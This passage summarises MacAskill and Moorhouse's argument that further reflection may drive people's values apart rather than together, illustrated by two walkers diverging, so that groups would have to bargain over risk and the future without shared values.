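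Further reflection might bring people closer together, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that it would produce widespread agreement. People may agree as much as they do now only because they have hardly begun to reflect. Two people who walk in different directions from the same place are still close together after ten metres, but may be far apart after a hundred miles. If values diverge like that, groups will disagree about how much risk is worth taking to stay ahead, and they will have to bargain over the future without agreeing on its value.
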